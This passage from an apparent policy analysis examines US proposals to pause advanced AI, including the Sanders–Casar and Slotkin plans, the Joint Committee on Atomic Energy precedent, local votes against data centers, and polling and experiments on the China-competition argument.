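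Sanders and Casar answer with diplomacy. Their bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and their summary adds export controls as a tool. Sanders compared the task to nuclear arms control, saying that Ronald Reagan had been smart enough to sit down with Mikhail Gorbachev. But under Reagan, the United States began putting new missiles in Europe in 1983, four years before the two leaders signed the treaty that eliminated them. The Sanders–Casar bill would instead impose the American pause immediately and leave negotiations until afterward, which gives China less to gain from agreeing.

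After the midterms, Casar began discussing a narrower measure than the September bill. In early November, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The next day, Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. He later said that a "skinny bill" on this alone might win some Republican support in the new Congress. Such a bill would need to define recursive self-improvement, a term the September bill uses once without defining.

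### Slotkin's case from national security

On December 6, three days after Jensen Huang's Senate testimony about chips reaching China, Slotkin called for an immediate halt to development of the most advanced models, construction of new data centers, and sales of powerful chips to China. Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, reported that this was her first such call. McNamara (2026), in *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects*, reported that her plan also includes an "AI Bill of Rights."

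Slotkin was a CIA analyst and Pentagon official before she ran for office, so she is harder to portray as indifferent to China than Sanders is. She also combines economic and national-security arguments more openly than he does. Slotkin (2026), in *Now is the moment for action*, says leaders must act for the future of the economy, work and national security. A year earlier, she and seven other Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons, objected to the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, calling it "a colossal economic and national security failure" (Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin, Colleagues, Voice Opposition to President Trump’s Authorization to Sell NVIDIA H200*).

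Stopping chip sales is meant to deal with the objection that defeated other pauses. Suppose American companies lead by *G* months and halt completely, while chip controls slow China to a fraction *c* of the speed it would otherwise have. Then:

time until China draws level = *G* ÷ *c*

If the United States has a six-month lead and the controls don't slow China, it can pause for six months before China catches up. If the controls halve China's speed, it can pause for twelve. But the slowdown, *c*, includes only what new restrictions add, and China would keep the chips it already has. The measured lead is only three to seven months, so Slotkin's plan would allow a pause of a year or more only if the new restrictions worked very well.

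Slotkin's proposal has allies on chip limits, but they may not support the rest of it. Republicans such as Jim Banks were already claiming credit for the export controls in the defense bill. Republicans can support chip limits while opposing a pause, and Johnson and Vance had already explained why they would. The seven senators who signed the H200 statement with her had also committed themselves only on exports. Slotkin told Time that "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing," which may have pleased Democrats but was unlikely to help her recruit Republicans for a bipartisan committee.

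### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The most original part of Slotkin's plan is a Joint Committee on AI, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both parties and both chambers. Slotkin (2026) says it should have "full power to pass laws" and oversee the industry, "just as we did with nuclear energy in the 1940s." No committee can pass a law by itself, but the atomic committee came closer than most.

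Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in each group. The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the nuclear program, had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed," including about secrets. Every bill mainly about atomic energy went to the committee, which could send the same text to both chambers, whereas most joint committees can only study and report. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, who published a study of the committee in 1963, judged it probably the most powerful in the history of Congress.

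These powers would solve the problem of divided committee jurisdiction, which has stopped technology bills before. The SAFE encryption bill stalled in the 1990s because several House committees had jurisdiction over it. A single committee with trained staff and access to secrets could act much faster.

But the atomic committee usually wanted more nuclear technology. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the commission's scientific advisers recommended against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. Brien McMahon, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the committee, pressed President Truman to go ahead, partly because the Soviets might get one first. Truman agreed in January 1950. Committee members also backed a nuclear-powered airplane, which had cost about $1 billion and never flown on nuclear power when President Kennedy canceled it in 1961. In 1957 the committee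 produced a law that limited what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident.

The joint committee also did some useful oversight. From its public hearings in 1957, Americans learned a good deal about radioactive fallout, a danger the Atomic Energy Commission had played down. But by the 1970s, critics of nuclear power objected that the same people were promoting reactors and judging their safety. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 for much the same reason, giving safety to a separate regulator. Several of the joint committee's longtime leaders had retired, and other committees wanted a share of energy policy after the oil shock. House Democrats took away its power over legislation in January 1977, and Congress abolished it later that year.

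This is a mixed precedent for supporters of a pause. Members who join a committee on a technology often believe in it or represent places that profit from it. Secret briefings about a rival can lead them to favor faster development, as McMahon's case shows, and voters cannot check what the members were told. Slotkin could reduce the risk by writing safety into the committee's purpose and leaving the promotion of AI to others.

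A difference in ownership also weakens the comparison. In the 1940s the federal government owned the country's nuclear fuel and reactors, and private companies could not own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954. The committee therefore supervised an agency that had to answer its questions. AI belongs to private companies, so a new joint committee would have much less power over them unless Congress also created a regulator.

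### How towns voted on data centers

Slotkin's call to stop building data centers came a month after voters had done so in many places. CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict construction, in 10 states, on November 3, 2026. Voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a small town near Fargo. Applied Digital had broken ground on a $3 billion data center there the year before, which may have made the benefits easier to believe in or made opposition seem futile.

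The results are lopsided, but people organize ballot measures where many of their neighbors are already angry, so the results don't come from a random sample of the country. About 40 municipalities and townships are roughly 0.1 percent of the more than 35,000 in the United States.

Developers usually promise jobs and tax revenue. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and a study by its audit commission, *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), found some truth in both promises. As many as 1,500 people may work on a site at the height of construction. Once open, a typical 250,000-square-foot building employs about 50 people, about half of them through contractors. The revenue can be much more significant. In five Virginia localities with established data centers, the centers provided from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue.

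Supporters of data centers also argue that the country needs them to stay ahead of China. A column in Townhall, a conservative website, warned that a federal freeze would be "a boon to our adversaries" and would severely damage the economy. In October 2025 Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator from Arizona, spoke in support of a proposed AI data center at a planning meeting in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. She cited Trump's AI Action Plan and warned that federal preemption was coming, so the city should decide while it still could. The city council unanimously rejected the project that December.

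Opponents in the November votes cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Neighbors of data centers also complain of a constant hum from the cooling equipment. The Virginia auditors found that most data centers used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. They also found that data centers were covering the cost of their own electricity service under existing rates. But they expected growing demand to raise a typical household's bill at the state's largest utility by $14 to $37 a month by 2040, before inflation.

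### Why the national argument failed locally

A voter can fully accept the China argument and still vote against a nearby data center. In the notation used for Ted Cruz's argument, a rule is a mistake when *p* × *L* is greater than *B*. For one town, *p* is almost zero, because the company can build elsewhere and the United States will still have nearly as many data centers. *B*, which might be quiet nights or enough well water, is large for the people who live there. *L*, the loss from falling behind China, would have to be enormous for *p* × *L* to exceed *B*. But every town can reason this way, and if they all did, the companies would have nowhere to build.

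The effects also fall on different groups of people:

| Effect of a data center | Who feels it | What a local ban would change |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and generator exhaust | Neighbors | Prevents both |
| Water use | Everyone who shares the source | Helps, unless the project moves nearby |
| Higher electricity prices | Customers across the region | Little, if the company builds elsewhere on the grid |
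| Property taxes | The town, county and schools | Gives up the revenue |
| A stronger position against China | The whole country | Almost nothing |

A local vote therefore works well against noise but poorly against high electricity bills. A town that rejects a project may still pay the higher prices and get none of the tax revenue. A state rule making data centers pay for the power plants and lines they need would do more for voters angry about their bills, but the November ballot measures were about construction.

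Companies knew that electricity bills were a problem. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of supplying its data centers and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. That offer addressed the complaint about bills more directly than arguments about competition with China did. But neighbors had little means of enforcing the promise, and it did not address noise from the data centers.

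Chip factories were easier to justify to the public than data centers are. The CHIPS Act also used taxpayer money to support an industry for the sake of national security, but a large chip factory employs thousands of people after construction ends. A town that hosts a data center has to live with the noise while most of the profit goes elsewhere, and some residents expect AI to take their jobs. The argument that the project will help the US beat China doesn't address these concerns.

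### Voting against a building and wanting a pause

In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2026) argues that voters' anger is about more than land use and that they want a pause on AI itself. He founded Evitable, an organization that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, so he has an interest in reading the results that way. He may be right about some voters, but a ballot measure on zoning shows only how people want a piece of land to be used.

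Opponents of data centers hold a wide range of views about AI. Kremer criticizes data centers but wants America to win the AI race. The Townhall columnist called a federal ban "idiotic" but thought decisions about data centers should be as local as possible, so he could accept all the November results. An AP-NORC poll cited by Cappelletti found that 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 percent a year earlier. People with that concern can still use a chatbot every day, and cleaner power might satisfy them.

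Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez tried to join the campaign to pause AI with local opposition to data centers. Their Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop new data centers until Congress passed laws to make AI safe. Ocasio-Cortez defended it by citing surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electric bills together (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The combination gives people with a local complaint a reason to support a national halt. The alliance could split as soon as Congress passed a safety law, because construction would resume and neighbors would still object to the noise. The bill went to Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee and made no progress.

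Blocking buildings is also an indirect way to slow AI. A company refused in one county can try the next, or build in another country, and it can keep training models in the data centers it has. Krueger himself writes that people who want to stop AI "need to target the chips," which come from only a few manufacturers. Local refusals would slow development only if there were enough to leave companies short of sites with power. A campaign against data centers has to win in every town that a developer tries, whereas opponents of the SST could end the whole program by winning one vote in Congress.

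## What polls and experiments show about the China argument

Since at least 2024, pollsters have directly asked people to weigh AI safety against losing to China, a trade-off that voters did not face in the local votes on data centers. Most respondents have chosen caution, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the wording, and one version of the question split the public in September 2026.

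A poll records how people answer one wording at one time. It cannot show whether an argument changed their minds, because nobody knows what they would have said without hearing it. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different wordings. If only one group reads a text about China, any difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be chance must come from the text.

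### The arms-race experiment of 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported an early experiment on how Americans respond to arguments about competing with China. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them in June 2018. All of them first read that leading analysts saw an "AI arms race" beginning between the United States and China. One group of about 500 read nothing more, and three other groups of about 500 each read one additional text:

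- The pro-nationalist text described military and technology leaders who wanted the government to invest much more to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a National Security Council official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The arms-race-risk text warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control. It quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war.
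- The common-humanity text gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who also hoped that researchers could "create AI for the good of the world."

Everyone then rated two statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

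| Text | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Pro-nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Arms-race risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The pro-nationalist text is the closest of the three to the China argument, and it had no clear effect. Support for military investment was slightly lower among people who read it, but the difference was well within sampling error.

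The only effect Zhang and Dafoe found was that the arms-race-risk text reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%," but the share who agreed fell only three points, from 49 to 46 percent. Excluding people who said they did not know, the average rating fell from about 0.62 to 0.43, a drop of 0.19, or roughly 30 percent of a small starting value. The margin of error on the drop is about 0.16 in either direction, so the true effect could be close to zero.

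There are two more reasons to doubt it. The common-humanity text contained the same warning about catastrophic accidents, but the people who read it supported military investment as much as those who read nothing. And three texts and two statements make six comparisons. If no text had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5 percent level would be:

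1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 percent

The experiment could also have missed real effects. With two groups of 500 and opinion near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference between them is:

√(0.25 ÷ 500 + 0.25 ÷ 500) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

An experiment of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 9 points, which is 2.8 times the standard error. It would miss a real effect of 4 points about three times in four. The results are therefore good evidence that one short text does not change opinion dramatically, but they do not rule out an effect large enough to matter on a closely divided question.

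The design also limits what the experiment can show about the China argument. Even the group that read no extra text had just read about an arms race with China, so the experiment measured only the effect of additional text. Neither statement was about regulating AI companies.

People who wanted to outspend China were about as likely as anyone else to want to cooperate with it (the correlation between answers to the two statements was only −0.05). This result fits later polls well.

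### Newer experiments

Longer texts seem to have larger effects. In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University gave some of their 3,165 respondents a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, and gave others only a definition. The benefits article made its readers more optimistic about AI's impact, by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, but did not reduce their support for federal regulation. The risks article made its readers more pessimistic by 0.80 points and raised their support for regulation by 0.21.

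The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not apply this check to the group given no article. The groups may therefore have differed in attentiveness, which could have distorted the effects. In an earlier experiment, one-sentence messages changed support for developing AI by no more than three percentage points.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta tested environmental messages about AI on 2,142 Americans and measured their views on scales from −100 to 100. A text about AI's energy use lowered people's rating of its environmental impact by 29 points but raised their support for environmental rules on AI companies by only 5. A text about AI saving energy lowered support for those rules by 4 points, a drop that could be due to chance, and raised support for subsidizing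 AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points.

In both experiments, beliefs about AI changed much more than opinions about regulating it, and good news about AI did not clearly turn people against rules. This suggests that the economic half of the China argument, that the economy will grow if the government holds back, may do little to turn people against regulation. But neither experiment covered growth or foreign competition. The large effect on support for subsidies may also be a special case, because the text praised energy savings in buildings, which the subsidy would have paid for.

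*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, varied the features of a proposed regulation instead of the arguments for it. Respondents modestly preferred international to national rules for AI in workplaces and policing, and preferred them more strongly for military AI. An international rule would weaken the China argument because it would bind China too. But the results pool all seven countries, so they are only indirect evidence about Americans.

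A pilot in Zhang and Zu's *International Competition and Technological Preferences* comes closest to testing economic and security considerations together. They asked 199 Americans whether the government should encourage or restrict the use of a technology, and varied its economic potential and country of origin. Foreign ownership lowered support by 0.58 points on a scale where answers averaged about 3, while economic potential made almost no difference. But the question was about using foreign technology, not about regulating American companies, and the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

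None of these experiments compares the combined argument with its economic and security parts, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. The test would be simple to design. Researchers would give one group the economic argument, a second the security argument, a third both, and a fourth neither, then ask everyone about the same rule for American AI companies. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point difference between any two groups, they would need:

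2 × 0.25 × (2.8 ÷ 0.04)² = 2,450 people per group

That is 9,800 people, about five times as many as Zhang and Dafoe surveyed. A study that size would cost little compared with what AI companies spend on elections. Political campaigns often test messages privately, so some may already know the answer.

### Polls on American leadership

When pollsters ask only whether the United States should lead in AI, most people say yes. In the spring of 2025, the research organization RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the country to lead the world in AI, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent answered 6 or higher. The word "crucial" in the title is a little strong, since only 37 percent chose 10.

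Americans appear to place less importance on leading in AI when polls offer verbal answer choices instead of numbers. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 43 percent of 3,488 adults called American leadership extremely or very important, and about a third called it somewhat important. These results are compatible with RAND's, because someone who thinks leadership is somewhat important might well give it a 6 or 7.

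Pew Research Center also found that 36 percent of respondents thought China was more advanced in AI, while 12 percent thought the United States was. The strongest models are in fact American. People who make the China argument warn that China could overtake the United States, but many people think it already has. That belief might make them more anxious to catch up or less worried about losing the lead. Another third of respondents were not sure who was ahead, so many people asked about "falling behind" probably form an opinion on the spot.

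Competing with China ranks lower than several other goals when pollsters ask about them together. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also rated growing the economy highly, but slightly under half did so for competing with China. The economic part of the combined argument may therefore appeal to more people than the security part, at least when pollsters describe security as competition.

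*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported a similar ranking in a March 2026 survey sponsored by the Human Artistry Campaign. The campaign is a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens, so it had an interest in showing support for guardrails and copyright. Respondents also did not have to give up one goal for another.

Industry groups have also sponsored polls. In November 2024, the trade group TechNet and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 4,005 adults, and three in five said AI would help the United States compete with other countries, Axios reported. People who hold this view may still support strict rules.

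### Polls that make people choose

Several pollsters have asked people to choose between caution and speed in AI development, or between rules and a lead in AI. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that wants more cautious AI development, did so in a June 2024 poll reported by TIME. Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, asked a similar question in spring 2025 (*How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*) and again in April 2026, this time mentioning China (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*).

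A Fox News poll found one of the largest majorities for caution (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*), and the network's owners have less at stake in AI regulation than an advocacy group does. The AI Policy Institute published its newest results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Soon after Dario Amodei and other company leaders called for a slowdown, a Politico poll made respondents choose between options (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

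| Pollster or sponsor | Date and sample | Choice | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | June 2024, 1,040 people | "A careful controlled approach," or "as fast as possible" to be first | 75% of each party chose the careful approach | TIME |
| Change Research | March 2025, 2,299 registered voters | "Strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation," or fewer rules | 62% to 20% for strict rules | Change Research |
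| Fox News | December 2025, registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for careful | Balara |
| Change Research | April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if China might take the lead, or not | Majority for stricter rules | Swartz |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards | AI Policy Institute |
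| Politico | September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind | Split | Goddard |

Every poll in the table except Politico's shows a majority for caution. The sponsors range from an advocacy group to Fox News, so sponsorship alone can't explain the pattern. But most of the poll questions don't test the China argument properly, because they don't tell people that the US could lose its lead by being cautious.

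In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 question, for example, the careful option meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. A voter worried only about China could choose that option, so respondents were in effect choosing between two security arguments. The institute also found that 50 percent wanted the United States to use its advantage to enforce safety restrictions and stop anyone from building a powerful AI system, while 23 percent wanted to race China for a decisive advantage. The first option assumes that the United States can impose restrictions and still keep its advantage, which supporters of the China argument deny.

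The no-regulation option in the institute's 2026 question put all responsibility on the people who use AI, a position few opponents of regulation would defend. Ted Cruz, for example, says he wants to manage AI's risks as well as speed up its development.

Only Change Research's 2026 question and Politico's presented losing the lead as a possible downside, and their results differed. Politico asked about slowing down, which may sound like a bigger sacrifice than the stricter rules Change Research asked about. Politico's poll also came out days after President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown because he wanted to keep the lead, and his voters may have adopted his position. Because nobody randomly assigned the two wordings within the same sample, it is impossible to tell how much each difference affected the results.

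Neither question specified how likely a Chinese lead was or how much harm it would do, so respondents had to supply their own values for *p* and *L*, in the notation used for Cruz's argument. Two people who agree about what matters may therefore have answered differently only because they disagreed about how likely a Chinese lead was.

### How people can want both

Most Americans want the country to lead in AI and also want strict rules, and many must want both. In its March 2025 survey, Change Research found that 65 percent thought it worthwhile to try to keep the American lead over China, while 62 percent preferred strict rules. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, the share who gave both answers would be:

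65 + 62 − 100 = 27 percent

If the two opinions were unrelated, as in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, about 40 percent of people would hold both. A person can consistently hold both. Someone might think that rules would barely slow AI development, as Chris Murphy argues, or want America ahead so that it can be careful, as Amodei does. Others may want both rules and an American lead and never have had to choose between them.

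People who want both can swing a forced choice. Suppose that, out of 100 voters, 30 want strict rules whatever happens, 20 want to beat China whatever happens, and 50 want both. A pollster asks them three questions:

| Question | Rules first (30) | China first (20) | Want both (50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it important that America leads? | No | Yes | Yes | 70 yes |
| Should development be careful or fast? | Careful | Fast | 40 careful, 10 fast | 70 careful |
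| Is it acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind China? | Yes | No | 20 yes, 30 no | 50 yes |

A campaigner could quote the first result as support for a race, the second as support for caution, and the third as proof of a divided country, even though no respondent changes their mind between questions. The numbers are invented, but the three results look much like those of RAND, Fox News and Politico.

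The alternative offered can also change a poll's result a lot. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, 57 percent of voters chose to ban a local data center when the alternative was building one without any AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent chose the identically worded ban when the alternative included mandatory safeguards. Similarly, voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no rules by 63 to 17 percent, but preferred safety standards to a ban by 66 to 21. A campaign for a pause and a company opposed to one could therefore each find a result to cite.

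### Polls on a pause

An introductory sentence can influence answers too. In summer 2025, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a temporary pause on AI systems that could outperform humans at most tasks. The question began "Some experts have proposed," and described the pause as lasting "until stronger regulations are in place." According to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67 percent supported the pause and 16 percent opposed it.

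People read in that introduction that experts support a pause, but not that other experts oppose one or that China might continue. A fairer test would add a warning about China for half the sample. With about 750 people in each half, the test would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 7 points or more. If support fell from 67 percent to 60, the warning would have had a real effect, but most people would still support a pause.

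Polling by the conservative group America's New Majority Project suggests that warnings about China affect public opinion. More people saw a Chinese lead in AI as the greater risk to American safety than saw rapid domestic development that way. The group concluded that the threat from China "can soften support" for restrictions, but that support for rapid development remained a minority position. The second finding is more credible than the first because it hurts the group's own case for a strong American lead.

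Since September 2026, pollsters have asked more about slowing AI than about pausing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is closer to Amodei's position than to Bernie Sanders's. In October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters in another study opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all. People can hold both opinions if they want useful AI to keep improving but want companies to stop short of superintelligence.

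### Where the parties differ

Republicans and Democrats differ more about China than about safety rules.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lead over China is worthwhile (March 2025) | 53% | 80% | Change Research |
| American leadership is extremely or very important (June 2026) | 34% | 54% | Pew Research Center |
| Support export controls on AI (June 2026) | 61% | 72% | AI Policy Institute |
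| Want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems (June 2026) | 88% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |

Republicans are therefore the most open to the China argument, but it has not turned most of them against regulation. In Change Research's 2026 poll, Republicans were less supportive of stricter rules than Democrats were, but more of them supported the rules than opposed them, even when warned about China.

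Cooperation with other countries divides the parties more sharply. In May 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. They split 51 to 49, with six in ten Democrats favoring coordination and six in ten Republicans favoring independence. This is a problem for supporters of a pause, who usually answer the China argument by proposing an agreement that binds China too. The Republicans most worried about China may also be the least willing to negotiate one.

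### From opinions to votes and laws

People can find an argument convincing and still favor the other side. In 2025 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation showed 1,202 adults arguments against requiring government tests for AI systems that make important decisions about people. Between 59 and 69 percent found those arguments convincing, including a warning that too much caution would hurt innovation. The program still concluded that the public was more wary of unconstrained AI than of government regulation. A company that tests its China argument by asking whether people find it convincing could easily overestimate its effect on their opinions.

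Most experiments also measure answers minutes after people read a text, before they can hear a rebuttal or see an opposing ad. Chong and Druckman found that frames have different effects when they compete, and the Georgia State researchers listed competing messages about AI as a subject for future work. The published experiments therefore provide little evidence of how the China argument affects voters in an election, where they hear both sides.

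Support for regulation was broad by the fall of 2026. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI, even though the polling firm's results often favor Republicans. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), from the same month, 71 percent of respondents said they preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails.

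A poll question about AI alone cannot show how many people would change their vote over it. Someone who prefers a candidate with strict views on AI may still choose one with a plan to lower prices. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigners could make AI matter more to voters by talking about everyday harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, instead of catastrophe. The November votes against data centers were a response to such everyday harms.

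Legislators have followed public opinion more in stopping unpopular bills than in passing popular ones. The AI Policy Institute found that only 16 percent of voters, and 20 percent of Republicans, wanted to bar states altogether from regulating AI, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws. Although 78 percent chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation, Congress has not passed any for frontier AI. Opponents can win by delaying a bill at a single stage, so companies that use the China argument to block a federal rule do not need to persuade most of the public.
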